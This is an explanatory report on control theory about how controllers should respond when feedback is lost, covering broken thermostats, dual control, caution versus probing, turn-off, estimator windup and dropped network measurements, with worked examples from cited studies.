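# Should an AI system act less when it stops receiving feedback about its effects?

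## What feedback is, and what a system can do without it

Feedback is information about an action's effects that arrives early enough to influence the next action. A thermostat measures the room temperature before it turns the furnace on again, and a driver checks the speedometer before pressing the accelerator further. Control engineering is based on this loop of measuring, deciding and acting, and nearly every autonomous system contains a version of it.

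Feedback can stop because a sensor fails, a supervisor goes home, a radio message gets no reply, or a software tool returns an empty result. The system will still do something, even if it only switches itself off. Having less information is often a reason to do less, but stopping can also cause harm. If a heating system stops in a hard frost, the pipes freeze, and if a self-balancing scooter switches off, it falls over.

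### A room whose thermometer breaks

The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* opens with the example of a house heated by a gas furnace with a thermostat. The thermostat's thermometer is the sensor. The furnace is the actuator, the device that can change the temperature, and the furnace and house together are the plant. The controller compares the thermometer reading with the desired temperature and turns the furnace on or off. In the example, the air outside is at 50°F (10°C), and at 6 a.m. the thermostat setting rises from 55°F to 65°F. The furnace burns until the room is slightly warmer than 65°F, shuts off, and lights again when the room has cooled slightly below 65°F. The controller can work without figures for how much heat the furnace produces or the house loses, because it responds to their combined effect on the thermometer reading.

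Now suppose the thermometer breaks. If its reading sticks at 60°F, the furnace keeps running because the room always appears too cold. If the reading disappears, the controller at least has a sign that something is wrong. A system can choose a response to missing feedback only if it can tell that the feedback is missing.

The same chapter uses a car's cruise control to calculate how much a speed reading helps. One degree of throttle changes the car's speed by 10 mph, and this effect of one unit of action is called the plant gain. A 1% slope reduces the speed by 5 mph. A controller without a speedometer divides the desired speed by 10, so for 65 mph it opens the throttle by 6.5 degrees. The car then goes exactly 65 mph on a flat road but 60 mph on the slope, an error of 7.69%. A controller with a speedometer can instead open the throttle by 10 degrees for every mile per hour the car is below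 the desired speed. This figure is the controller gain, which measures how strongly a controller reacts to an error. With this controller, the slope changes the speed by only 0.0769%. Feedback also reduces the error from a wrong estimate of the plant gain. Without feedback, if the engine is 20% weaker than the controller was designed for, the car goes 20% too slow.

This strong reaction becomes dangerous when the sensor fails. If the speedometer reading drops to zero, the rule of 10 degrees per mile per hour gives 650 degrees of throttle, a hundred times the setting of the controller without a speedometer. In a real car that means full throttle. A feedback controller will switch to sensible control without its sensor only if an engineer has built in that change. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, which accompanies a control textbook, lists instability and the spread of sensor noise into the system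 among the drawbacks of feedback, and a controller may do better without a sensor that has gone bad.

### Three kinds of information

"Feedback" covers at least three things. State feedback measures conditions in the world after an action, such as the temperature of a room. An outcome signal shows how good the result was, such as a reward or a person's approval. In a heated house, it might be a complaint or someone adjusting the thermostat. An acknowledgement confirms that a device received a command and carried it out.

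State feedback and outcome signals can disagree even when both are accurate. A thermostat near a fire in the living room can show 68°F while someone in the study is uncomfortably cold. One of the textbook's authors has this problem at home because his new kitchen ovens stand against the wall that holds the thermostat, so he gets cold when dinner is baking on a cold day.

Acknowledgements matter once the thermostat and the boiler switch are separate devices. *DT92 Wireless Digital Room Thermostat* (2015) describes a Honeywell product in which a wall unit sends radio commands to a relay box, which switches the boiler. The radio works in both directions, and a flame symbol on the wall unit shows the relay's actual position. Heatmiser, another thermostat maker, sells units with one-way radio, which send a signal every 20 minutes and get no confirmation that it arrived.

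A system can lose any one of these and keep the others. When the family goes on holiday, the outcome signal stops, but the thermometer and the relay reports continue. When the thermometer fails, the relay box still confirms each command, but this shows only that the relay switched, not how warm the room is. When the radio link fails, the wall unit still measures the temperature, but its commands no longer reach the relay box and it no longer gets acknowledgements.

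One kind of feedback can partly replace another. For example, a rising temperature is evidence that the boiler received its command, though it takes some minutes to appear. What the controller does while it waits depends on the command, because repeating "switch on" is harmless but repeating "give one more dose" may do serious harm.

### Present knowledge and later correction

A policy is a rule that picks an action from the information at hand. The simplest policies are open-loop, meaning that they follow a plan fixed in advance and use no measurements taken along the way. Running a heater for 12 minutes in every hour is an example. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition. The history before step t is the list of all earlier actions u and observations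 y, starting with u₀ and y₀. An open-loop policy chooses the same action at step t whatever that history contains.

Engineers commonly call any controller that uses measurements "closed loop". In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, the control theorists Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) use the term more narrowly, as this report does from here on. They distinguish a feedback policy, which uses past measurements but does not account for future ones, from a closed-loop policy, which does both. The values of future measurements are not yet available, but a closed-loop policy can use their statistics: when they will arrive, how accurate they will be, and how they depend on what the system does now.

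*Nonlinear Fisher Particle Output Feedback Control* (Flayac, Dahia and colleagues, 2023) describes a class between the two that allows for only the next few measurements. The paper notes that many practical controllers are of the plain feedback type, which makes a new plan at each step from the current estimate, as though no further measurements would come. In the paper's application, a drone has a map of the terrain and an instrument that measures only height. It learns little about its position over a plain and more over uneven ground, so a closed-loop policy, which allows for future measurements, can prefer the uneven route. Choosing actions both for their direct effect and for what they will reveal is called dual control.

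Future readings matter because they let a controller act before it knows how large its effect will be. Suppose an hour of burning warms a room by either 5 or 15 degrees Fahrenheit, nobody knows which, and the room is 10 degrees too cold. With a working thermometer, the controller can light the furnace at full power immediately and turn it off when the room is warm, after two hours at the slower rate or forty minutes at the faster one. Without a thermometer, it must choose a duration in advance. An hour leaves the room either 5 degrees too cold or 5 degrees too warm, and any other duration is also wrong in at least one of the two cases.

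Losing feedback therefore takes away two things, at different speeds. Knowledge of the present fades gradually. A minute after the thermometer fails, its last reading is still nearly right. The chance to correct a mistake disappears immediately and doesn't return until the outage ends. In Bar-Shalom and Tse's two-step example, even the best possible policy ends with an action of the open-loop type, because no later decision can use a further measurement. A permanent outage puts every remaining action in that position. But if the outage is temporary, and someone will replace the thermometer in the morning, the system can postpone whatever can wait until then.

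How much a system loses without feedback varies widely. In the standard textbook model, with a linear system, random noise and measurements whose quality does not depend on the actions, Maynard-Zhang and colleagues show that the advantage of feedback over the best fixed plan grows in proportion to the running time. They then study a system with a single state variable in which weak actions produce weak measurements. If those weak measurements carry little enough information, no policy beats the best fixed plan by more than a constant amount, however long the system runs. Their system also settles down when left alone, which keeps the errors of a blind plan within bounds. A Segway, the textbook's example of a system that is unstable by itself, does not settle down, so nothing keeps a blind plan's errors within bounds.

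### Five responses

A system that has lost feedback can do one of five things, or some mixture of them.

- It can carry on, applying its normal rule with an estimate in place of the missing measurement. Control theorists speak of certainty equivalence when a controller acts on its best estimate as if it were known to be true.
- It can act less strongly because the effect of each action is uncertain. The technical name is caution.
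- It can probe, which means acting partly in order to learn from the response. Someone with a broken thermometer might run the boiler for ten minutes and feel whether the radiator warms up.
- It can switch to a fallback, a simple behaviour that a designer fixed in advance for times when normal operation cannot continue.
- It can halt. To stop acting altogether is itself an action with effects.

Makers of heating controls have chosen differently among these. Heatmiser's receiver has a fallback. After two missed signals, or 40 minutes, it heats the affected zone for 12 minutes in every hour until the signal returns. The company chose this because the batteries might fail in midwinter while the owner is away, and the room could freeze. A Danfoss thermostat halts, switching the heating off if its sensor comes loose or short-circuits. This is probably partly because the device can also hold a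 floor below a maximum temperature, and unmeasured heat could damage the floor.

According to *DT92 Wireless Digital Room Thermostat*, Honeywell lets the installer choose whether the relay box switches off or runs 20% of the time when the radio link fails. If the temperature measurement fails instead, the unit keeps operating as if the load were 10%. The house and boiler are the same in both cases, and only the missing information differs. These are designers' judgements, not experimental results, but they show that knowing only that feedback has stopped is not enough to decide what a system should do.

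### What "acting less" can mean

Acting less can mean taking smaller actions, fewer actions, more reversible actions or no action, and a system can do less in one of these senses but more in another, even when it only controls a boiler. Over a day without a signal, Heatmiser's fallback turns the heating on 24 times and delivers 4.8 hours of heat. A receiver that stayed on after its last command would take fewer actions, since it would never switch, but it would deliver 24 hours of heat, five times as much. Smaller actions don't always produce less heat either, since a burner at a fifth of its power all day gives off as much as one at full power for a fifth of the day.

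Ranking actions by reversibility gives yet another order. In a frost, more heating is easier to undo than less, because opening a window cools an overheated room, but warming a cold room doesn't repair a burst pipe. If the room has a wooden floor that warps in the heat, the order could reverse.

"No action" can mean sending no new command or sending the command to stop. Heatmiser warns owners who disable the fallback that their heating could then stay on or off, depending on its state when the signal was lost. Even a command to stop may not turn the heating off completely. When someone presses the off button on Honeywell's thermostat, it still keeps the room at 5°C by default to prevent frost, and an installer has to set a true "off" separately.

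### Systems that learn from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system works out its policy by trial and error. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the basic cycle. The learner, or agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action that its policy selects, and then observes the next state and a reward, a single number that indicates how well it is doing. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, so an action with a poor immediate reward can still be the best one if it leads to larger rewards later. The observed state is state feedback and the reward is an outcome signal, and an agent can lose the reward while still observing the state. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a human supervisor who provides the rewards and then leaves. The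 agent sees no more rewards, but its task is unchanged, because the supervisor would still give the same ones if present. A finished policy of this kind needs only the state to choose an action. The reward is used to improve the policy, so losing it matters most to an agent that is still learning.

### Four questions to ask of each case

What a system can do without feedback depends partly on whether it knows how strong its actions are. A homeowner who knows from past winters that 12 minutes of heating an hour keeps the house at a tolerable temperature can heat it for weeks without checking the temperature. With an unfamiliar boiler, the same plan is a guess. When the strength of an action is uncertain, a larger action makes the result less certain as well as larger, and the mathematical case for caution is based on this.

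Whether doing nothing is safe for the boiler depends on the weather. For the Segway, it is never safe during a ride, so a rule that halts the controller whenever a sensor fails would guarantee a fall.

Acting can restore lost feedback in some environments but not in others. Heating a room does not repair a broken thermometer, but Kazemipour and colleagues describe environments in which the agent can make hidden rewards visible again, for example by pressing a button or moving to an area that has instruments. In such environments, a system that acts less may stay uninformed. In one of the cases that Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated, a controller whose first action is zero learns nothing from it about how strong its effects are.

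Some mistakes correct themselves, as when a room that is 5 degrees too warm cools overnight. Others need someone to notice them before they can be fixed, and the outage that caused the error may also hide it. If the thermometer is broken and the family is away, a frozen pipe can go undetected until the thaw.

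## A controller that does not know how strong its actions are

A controller with a perfect sensor can measure exactly where the system is now, but it cannot tell how far its next action will move the system unless it knows its plant gain, the effect of one unit of action. It learns about the gain by acting and measuring the result, so acting less gives it less information about the gain.

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum developed the theory of this problem in 1960 and 1961 and called it dual control. Bernhardsson and Åström summarise his idea in *Adaptive Control*: "Control should be directing as well as investigating!" The encyclopedia article *Dual control theory* gives the example of a driver in a new car who wants a cheap and smooth trip but also tries a few test manoeuvres to learn how the car accelerates, brakes and steers. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming, which works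 backwards from the last decision to the first, yields the best policy in principle, but Wittenmark (2002) points out in *Adaptive dual control* that the calculation is far too large for most real systems. Bar-Shalom and Tse's two-step example is small enough to work through mostly by hand.

### The last action

The system has a single state variable x, and the controller wants to keep it at zero. From one period to the next it follows the rule

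x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) + c + v(k).

Here u is the action and b is the plant gain. A fraction a of the present deviation carries over, c is a steady push away from zero, and v is random noise with variance Q. The controller knows a and c, starts at x(0) = 0 and measures x exactly after each period. It has only an estimate b̂ of b and a variance σ², which measures how far b is likely to be from b̂. It takes two actions, u(0) and u(1), and its loss is half the sum of x(1)², x(2)², r·u(0)² and r·u(1)², where r sets how heavily actions count.

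Working backwards means starting with u(1). No decision comes after it, so whatever it reveals about b is useless, and the controller only has to make x(2)² + r·u(1)² as small as possible on average. Write x for the measured x(1) and u for u(1). The expected square of a random quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. The average of x(2) is ax + c + b̂u. Its variance is σ²u² + Q, because the action multiplies the error in the gain. The expected cost, leaving out the factor of one half, is therefore

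(ax + c + b̂u)² + σ²u² + Q + ru².

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the best last action:

u = −b̂(ax + c) / (r + b̂² + σ²).

A certainty-equivalent controller treats its estimate as the truth, so it uses the same formula without σ². Since σ² makes the denominator larger, uncertainty about the gain always shrinks the last action. With r = 0, b̂ = 1 and σ² = 1, the last action is half as large as the certainty-equivalent one.

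Suppose that in this case x would be 10 in the next period if the controller did nothing. The certainty-equivalent action of −10 brings the average to zero but adds a variance of 100, so the expected squared deviation is 100, the same as with no action. An action of −5 leaves an average of 5 and adds a variance of 25, for a total of 50. Noise adds the same amount in all three cases. The benefit of caution depends on how large the uncertainty is compared with the estimate. If the standard deviation of the gain is half its estimated value, the best action is 80% of the certainty-equivalent one.

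This is the mathematical case for acting less when feedback ends.

### What the first action can reveal

The first action is different because the controller will see x(1) before it chooses u(1), and x(1) contains evidence about b. Bar-Shalom and Tse split the expected cost of a first action into three parts. The deterministic part is the cost if the estimates were correct and there were no noise. The caution part comes from uncertainty that the action cannot reduce but can magnify, and it grows with the size of the action. The probing part is the cost of the uncertainty that will remain at the next decision. It falls as the action grows, because the effect of a larger action is easier to distinguish from the noise. The best first action minimises the sum of the three parts.

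Their formulas for the three parts are approximations, so they used simulation to find the true optimum. They simulated 10,000 runs for each first action they tried, always followed by the best last action, and looked for the first action with the lowest average cost. They did this for seven sets of parameters. For five of these, the table compares the best first action with the certainty-equivalent one.

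| Case | What distinguishes it | Certainty-equivalent action | Cost | Best action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | acting is expensive (r = 1) | 2.53 | 18.16 | 1.63 | 17.23 |
| II | acting is cheap (r = 0.2) | 5.30 | 17.18 | 2.46 | 12.50 |
| III | as II, with five times the noise variance | 5.30 | 18.47 | 2.85 | 14.54 |
| IV | as II, but the estimated gain is zero | 0 | 24.10 | 1.67 | 17.60 |
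| VII | x(1) carries no cost; smaller a and c | 0.34 | 0.656 | 0.85 | 0.605 |

In Case I, the estimated gain is −0.5 with a variance of 0.5, so even its sign is uncertain. The best first action is about a third smaller than the certainty-equivalent one, but it reduces the loss by only 5%. In Case II, actions are lightly penalized, so a certainty-equivalent controller makes a much larger first move, and acting more cautiously reduces the loss by 27%. The best first action is smaller than the certainty-equivalent one in five of the seven cases.

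A future measurement can be a reason to do less now. Bar-Shalom and Tse also tested a method that allows for uncertainty in the gain b but plans as if no more measurements were coming. In Case II, it chooses 2.69, while the optimum is 2.46. The likely reason is that the best policy delays some of the correction until later measurements improve the estimate of the gain. In Case III, which has more noise, the method again chooses 2.69, but the optimum is 2.85. The added noise makes small actions less informative, so the controller has to act more strongly to learn the same amount.

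In Case VII, the best first action is two and a half times the certainty-equivalent one. Case VII does not penalize the deviation after the first period, so testing the system does little harm, and what the controller learns improves the only result that counts. Bar-Shalom and Tse write that caution outweighs probing in every case except Case IV, which is hard to reconcile with this optimum. Their approximate dual controller chose 0.08 in Case VII and did worse than the controller that ignored uncertainty (0.681 against 0.656).

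### Not knowing which way an action pushes

In Case IV, the clearest example, the estimated gain is zero with a variance of 0.5, so the estimate gives no indication of whether a positive action will raise or lower x. This is like standing under an unfamiliar shower that is too hot, with an unmarked tap. The other parameters are a = 0.7, c = 3.5, Q = 0.2 and r = 0.2. If the controller does nothing, the steady push takes x to about 3.5 and then to about 5.95.

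Suppose first that the sensor has failed, so that the controller must fix both actions in advance. Since b is zero on average, every term in the expected cost that contains b to the first power disappears. What remains is

24.08 + ½[0.5·u(0)² + 0.5·(0.7·u(0) + u(1))² + 0.2·u(0)² + 0.2·u(1)²].

Each term in the brackets is a square with a positive coefficient, so any action other than zero raises the cost. The best plan is to do nothing, which gives a cost of about 24.

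Now suppose the sensor works. After a first action of u(0), the measurement of x(1) reduces the variance of the gain from 0.5 to

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5·u(0)²).

An action of zero leaves the variance of b at 0.5. A test action of 1.67 reduces it to about 0.06, which gives the controller a useful estimate of b for the last-action formula. For example, if the true value of b is 0.7 and there is no noise, the test pushes the wrong way, and x(1) is 4.67 instead of 3.5. But the controller now estimates b at about 0.61 and responds with an action of −6.5, so the state ends at 2.2 instead of 5.95. The total cost is 17.9, compared with 23.8 for doing nothing. If the true value of b is −0.7, the test happens to push the right way, and the total cost is 6.8.

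The test reduces the total loss less when the true gain is close to zero, because knowing a weak gain doesn't help much. Averaged over all possible gains, the test adds about 1 to the loss in the first period and takes about 7.5 off the loss in the second. A test action of −1.67 would work as well as 1.67. The first small increase in the action from zero lowers the second-period loss by dozens of times as much as it raises the first-period loss. The net benefit of each further increase is smaller, and it reaches zero at 1.67.

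Four of the methods that Bar-Shalom and Tse compared chose zero, at a cost of 24.10. One was certainty equivalence and one was the method that ignores future measurements. The other two allowed for learning, but they approximated around the certainty-equivalent plan, which here is to do nothing. Only Bar-Shalom and Tse's own dual controller chose a nonzero action to test its effect. It overshot, choosing 2.40, but still reduced the cost to 18.70.

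In the other cases, the controller learned about b partly by accident, because acting to reduce x also gave it information about b. In Case IV, acting has no direct benefit, so a method that considers only the direct effects of actions does not act and learns nothing about b this way.

The controller should start with a sizeable test action if it will get a later measurement, and do nothing if it won't. It knows equally little about the plant gain in both cases, so to choose between them it has to know whether its next measurement will arrive. That depends on the sensor, not the gain. Doing nothing is the best option when the sensor has failed, but it is still a bad one, because the deviation grows to almost 6.

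### How much the answer depends on the stakes

The value of a test depends on how the controller can use the result. *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement* (Bar-Shalom, 1985) collects several studies that measure this value by comparing the three parts of the cost. In one, a guidance system has 20 steps to steer towards a target and starts with poor estimates of six parameters. Only the final position matters, and the penalty for acting is small. Probing accounts for about 80% of the expected cost at the first step. In 20 simulated runs, a dual controller reduced the cost by about 85% compared with certainty equivalence.

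Two models of the US economy, estimated from the same data under different assumptions, gave quite different results. The goal was to keep output, investment and consumption on target for seven quarters by changing government spending. In a small model with five unknown parameters, the caution part dominated and probing had almost no value. In a larger model with three unknown parameters, the deterministic part dominated, so a planner could more or less ignore the uncertainty. A recommendation to be cautious may therefore depend as much on the choice of model as on the economy.

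Bar-Shalom also varied the weight on the final state in another two-step problem with an unknown gain, where the estimated gain is not zero and there is no steady push. With a low weight, the cost curve has one minimum, and the best first action is close to the certainty-equivalent one. With a high weight, the curve has a peak near zero and a minimum on each side, so a small action is worse than a stronger one in either direction. Reducing the noise made the peak higher and the two minima sharper, because a test action would then reveal more about the gain.

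A decade earlier, the control theorist Murray Wonham had argued that allowing for randomness brings only marginal gains unless the disturbances are very large, in which case the system is useless anyway. The guidance problem is a good counterexample, because its uncertainty is large at the start but the controller can remove most of it by acting.

### Turn-off

A cautious controller can stay cautious for a long time, because its small actions reveal little about the gain. Suppose a simpler plant has no memory, its output is b·u plus noise of variance 1, and the controller wants an output of 1. The controller's estimate of the gain b is 0.1, with a variance of 1. If it plans each action as though it were the last, and there is no penalty for acting, the caution formula gives an action of about 0.1. The noise almost hides the effect of such a small action, so the variance of the gain falls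 by only 1%. If the estimate stays at 0.1, the controller needs about 50 actions to halve the variance. A certainty-equivalent controller would choose an action of 10 and remove 99% of the variance in one step, but if the true gain is 1, the output would jump to about 10.

If the gain also drifts over time, the cautious controller can become less certain of it. This happens when drift adds more than about 1% to the variance in each period, which is more than the controller's small actions can remove. As the variance grows, the controller acts even less, and the next measurement provides less information about the gain. Control engineers call this turn-off, which Wittenmark discussed in *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971). According to Ritschel's course notes, *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), turn-off usually occurs when the plant gain or the control signal is small.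 Ritschel recommends cautious controllers for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so, and calls them unsuitable for general time-varying systems.

The controller receives accurate state feedback throughout, but the measurements contain no information about the gain because the controller has stopped doing anything that would reveal it. Here, acting less causes the lack of information, so a controller that waits for better information before acting again could wait forever.

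The best-known test involved helicopter vibration. Rotor blades meet uneven air on every turn, which shakes the airframe. A controller can cancel some of this vibration by moving the blades at multiples of the rotor's speed, but it doesn't know in advance how strong the effect of these movements will be. Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis (1985), in *Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon*, simulated a simplified linear version with constant but unknown parameters. The cautious controller turned off in many instances. A dual controller avoided both this and the sudden bursts of activity that can follow a quiet period, and it performed better than the cautious and certainty-equivalence controllers. *An investigation of adaptive controllers for helicopter vibration*, a related NASA-funded study, found that cautious control sometimes gives unacceptable vibration.

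An earlier simulation of the same kind, which Bar-Shalom includes in his report, compares the approaches for a controller with two inputs and six unknown parameters. After ten steps, the total cost, averaged over 100 runs, was 15.17 for certainty equivalence, 8.43 for caution and 7.43 for a dual controller that looked two steps ahead. Adding some extra probing to the dual controller lowered the cost to 7.22. The certainty-equivalent controller learned fastest by far and had the lowest vibration from the third step on, but it had already incurred a cost of 13.56 in the first two steps by driving the system hard with bad estimates. Limits on the real controls would rule out such large inputs.

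The cautious controller had the lowest cost for the first three steps, and the dual controller overtook it only at the fourth, so caution would have been the right choice for a very short flight. The cautious controller also learned, but more slowly. Its cost per step fell from 1.72 to 0.38, so on average it did not get completely stuck in these runs.

### Inputs that reveal little

A controller can also act strongly but learn little if its actions are too regular. Engineers call an input persistently exciting if it varies enough to reveal the unknown parameters of a model. Bernhardsson and Åström give the exact condition. Let c(k) be the long-run average of u(i)·u(i−k), the input multiplied by its own value k steps earlier. These averages form an n-by-n matrix with c(0) along the main diagonal, c(1) next to it, and so on. The input is persistently exciting of order n if this matrix is positive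 definite, which means that no fixed weighted sum of n successive inputs vanishes in the long run. A constant input has order 1, because the difference between one value and the next is always zero. A sine wave has order 2. An input that switches at random between two levels has a much higher order and suits models with many unknown parameters.

To see why a constant input isn't enough, suppose each output of a plant is a times the last output plus b times the last input. Under a constant input u, the output settles at bu/(1−a), which is 2u both for a plant with a = 0.5 and b = 1 and for one with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2. The controller cannot tell these plants apart from the settled output, however long it watches, although the first responds much faster to a change.

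Good control can hide the same information. Bernhardsson and Åström show that a controller cannot estimate a and b separately if it always applies u = −k·y, where y is the output. Adding any number to b and k times that number to a leaves the relation between its measurements unchanged. For example, with k = 0.5, a plant with a = 0.9 and b = 1 behaves just like one with a = 1.4 and b = 2, because in both, each output is 0.4 times the last one, plus noise. But if the controller stops acting, deviations shrink by 10% per step in the first plant and grow by 40% per step in the second. A long record of smooth operation under one fixed rule therefore cannot show whether it is safe to switch the controller off.

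### Old data and sudden bursts

Plants change with age, load and weather, so many adaptive controllers give old data less weight. A common way is to multiply the weight of every past measurement by a forgetting factor, such as 0.98, at each step. The estimator, the part of the controller that calculates the gain, then divides its variance by 0.98 at each step and lowers it again according to how much information the new measurement adds. If new measurements add no information, the variance grows by a factor of 1/0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 7.5, after 100 steps and about 430 after 300. Engineers call this estimator windup, and it can happen even if the plant has not changed.

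During windup, the growing variance shrinks a cautious controller's actions and helps to turn the controller off. A certainty-equivalent controller ignores the variance when it chooses an action, but the variance still determines how far its estimate moves after a surprise. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the variance of the gain is 0.1. If the controller applies an input of 0.1 and the output is one unit lower than expected, the estimated gain falls by about 0.01. Now suppose the controller has no need to act for 300 steps. Because the input is zero, the measurements contain no information about the gain, and its variance grows 430-fold. When the controller next applies an input of 0.1, the same surprise lowers the estimate by about 3. A correct estimate of 1 becomes −2, and the controller starts pushing in the wrong direction.

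The result is a burst, in which the output swings widely. These large swings provide enough information to correct the estimate and reduce the variance. Once the system settles, the inputs become uninformative again and the variance grows until the next burst. A cautious controller can also produce bursts. It applies a fraction of the estimated correction, so if the deviation grows large enough, even a small fraction is a large action based on a poor estimate.

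### Remedies

One group of remedies protects the estimate while information is scarce. A controller can freeze adaptation, keeping its estimate and variance fixed whenever the input is too small or too regular to be informative. It can use a dead zone, ignoring prediction errors no larger than the usual noise. Or it can use directional forgetting, discounting old data only for the combinations of parameters that new data are measuring. These measures prevent windup but provide no new information about the plant. If the plant changes while the estimate is frozen, the controller will keep using the old value.

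Other remedies produce information. Ritschel describes a controller with a minimum action size. When caution would make an action smaller than that, the controller uses the minimum size in the same direction. He notes that this does not prevent turn-off but adds a disturbance when it happens. A controller can also cap its own variance so that caution never shrinks the action too far. Or it can add a small test signal, such as random switching between two levels, all the time or only at certain moments.

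A more systematic method rewards the controller for improving its next estimate. For a plant without memory and a target w, one of Ritschel's control laws reduces to

u = b̂w / (b̂² − ρp),

where p is the variance of the gain and ρ is a number that the designer chooses. Setting ρ to −1 gives the cautious controller, and zero gives certainty equivalence. A positive value makes the action larger than certainty equivalence would, and the more uncertain the gain, the larger it becomes. With b̂ = 1, w = 1 and p = 0.5, the action is 0.67 for ρ = −1, 1 for ρ = 0 and 1.33 for ρ = 0.5. The formula needs a limit on the size of the action, because the denominator approaches zero as ρp approaches b̂².

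The better group of remedies depends on why information is scarce. If the sensor has failed, a test signal disturbs the plant and reveals nothing, so the controller should freeze its estimate. If the sensor works but the inputs vary too little to be informative, an occasional test signal is better, because freezing could preserve a wrong estimate.

### When a test costs too much

A controller must decide how strongly to probe using the same poor estimates that probing is meant to improve. Norman (1976), in *First Order Dual Control*, found a case in which this made probing worse than plain caution. The target was zero for the first nine periods and 10 for the tenth and last. Over 100 runs, the average loss was 19.0 for a dual controller and 15.1 for a cautious controller that didn't plan to learn. Certainty equivalence was much worse, at 72.1. Norman repeated the experiment twice, and the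 cautious controller did best both times.

One of his runs shows what went wrong. The true plant gain was 1, but the controllers first estimated it at 0.157. They also underestimated how long a deviation would last. The dual controller therefore calculated that it needed a large action to learn anything, and that the action would do little harm. Its action of −8.1 drove the state to −8.4, and it had to spend the next period undoing the damage. Its loss for the run was 47.7. The cautious controller began with an action of about −1 and finished with a loss of 12.4.

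Norman then raised the final target from 10 to 1,000, so that the last period mattered far more than the others. In 20 runs, the dual controller's average cost was 2,737 and the cautious controller's was 10,225. The tests were still clumsy, but knowing the gain accurately at the end now lowered the total cost by much more than the early mistakes raised it.

Parsi, Iannelli and Smith (2020) warn in *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* that rules forcing a controller to keep its inputs varied can also cause excessive testing once uncertainty has fallen. Their own method tests only where better knowledge would improve performance, and only within fixed safety limits.

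### Uncertain policy and uncertain persistence

Economists derived the caution formula separately. A central bank that changes its interest rate doesn't know exactly how strongly the economy will respond. In 1967, William Brainard argued that uncertainty about this multiplier, which plays the same role as the plant gain b, should make policy weaker. If the multiplier's standard deviation is half its estimated value, and there is no penalty for changing policy, the bank should aim to close 80% of the gap between the economy and its target, as the last-action formula implies.

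A central bank could also experiment to learn the multiplier. *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate* finds that, in a simple model where the bank learns over time, the best policy includes some experimentation but typically still responds less strongly than a policy that ignores the uncertainty. In this respect the bank's problem resembles Case I more than Case IV, probably because the bank at least knows the direction of its interest rate's effect.

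Brainard's result depends on which parameter is uncertain. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found that a central bank may need to respond more strongly when it doesn't know how much of today's inflation will persist into the next period. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces this exception to work by Roger Craine in 1979.

The reason is easiest to see with a single action whose effect the bank knows exactly. Let d be the gap between inflation and its target before the bank acts, and u the change that its action makes, so that d + u is the gap that remains. A fraction a of the remaining gap carries over to the next period, and the bank knows only that a has an average of â and a variance of s². Apart from noise, the expected cost over both periods, with r again as the price of acting, is

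(1 + â² + s²)(d + u)² + ru².

Uncertainty about the gain matters more when the action is larger, but uncertainty about persistence matters more when the action leaves a larger gap. A higher variance of persistence, s², therefore makes it more valuable to close the gap now. With r = 1 and â = 0.5, the best action closes 56% of the gap if the bank knows the persistence exactly, and 64% if s² = 0.5.

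## A controller whose messages are lost on the network

A controller can know its plant exactly and still lose track of it. Suppose it communicates with its sensor and its actuator over a wireless network that drops some messages. Measurements may fail to reach the controller, commands may fail to reach the actuator, and acknowledgements of the commands may fail to come back. These losses call for different responses, and one simple system is enough to compare them:

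x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k), with a = 1.2.

As before, x is the deviation from the target and u is the action. The plant gain is 1, and the controller has this value. Without action, a deviation grows by 20% per step, so doing nothing is not safe for long. In the examples with noise, each step also adds a random disturbance with variance 1.

### Lost measurements

Suppose first that every command arrives but some measurements don't. When a measurement is missing, the controller can use its model to compute a prediction x̂ by multiplying its last estimate by 1.2 and adding the command it sent. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, derived this rule from the Kalman filter, the standard method for combining predictions with noisy measurements. They treated a missing measurement as one with infinite noise, which gets no weight, so the filter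 keeps its prediction.

The prediction gets worse as the outage goes on, which might seem a reason to act on it less strongly. Let p be the variance of the prediction error. The expected squared deviation at the next step is

(a·x̂ + u)² + a²p + 1.

The uncertainty appears only in the term a²p, which does not contain the action u. With an unknown plant gain, the corresponding term was σ²u², so a smaller action reduced it. Here no action reduces the term, so the best action for a given prediction x̂ does not depend on how accurate the prediction is. If there is no penalty on acting, the best action is −1.2·x̂.

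The action also has no effect on later uncertainty. The controller knows its own command and can subtract the effect exactly, so without a new measurement the prediction error grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, plus noise. A larger command wouldn't change how informative the next measurement is, so the controller has nothing to gain from probing and no reason for caution.

Control theorists call this the separation of estimation and control. A designer can find the best estimator and the best controller independently and then connect them. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) proves this for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. The proof splits the expected cost into a part that no policy can change and a squared term that measures how far the action departs from the one the controller would choose if it could see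 the true state. The title of another recent paper, *Separation is Optimal for LQR under Intermittent Feedback* (2026), states the same conclusion for controllers with intermittent feedback.

Suppose the controller minimises the sum of x² and u², which penalises large commands as well as large deviations. The best controller gain is then about −0.79. If the sensor reports a deviation of 10 and then stops reporting, the controller sends commands of −7.9, −3.2, −1.3 and −0.5. The commands shrink because the controller applies the same gain to predictions that approach the target (10, 4.1, 1.7 and 0.7), not because it is becoming more cautious. The standard deviation of the prediction error rises from 1 after one step to 2.7 after four and 9.2 after ten. By then the true deviation may be as large as it was at the start, but the controller does almost nothing because the deviation is equally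 likely to be positive or negative.

Like the thermostat with the stuck thermometer, a controller that doesn't detect the outage keeps reacting to an old reading. If there is no penalty for acting and the old reading is 10, the controller sends −12 each time, and the deviation goes from 10 to 0, then −12, then −26.4.

### How many measurements are enough

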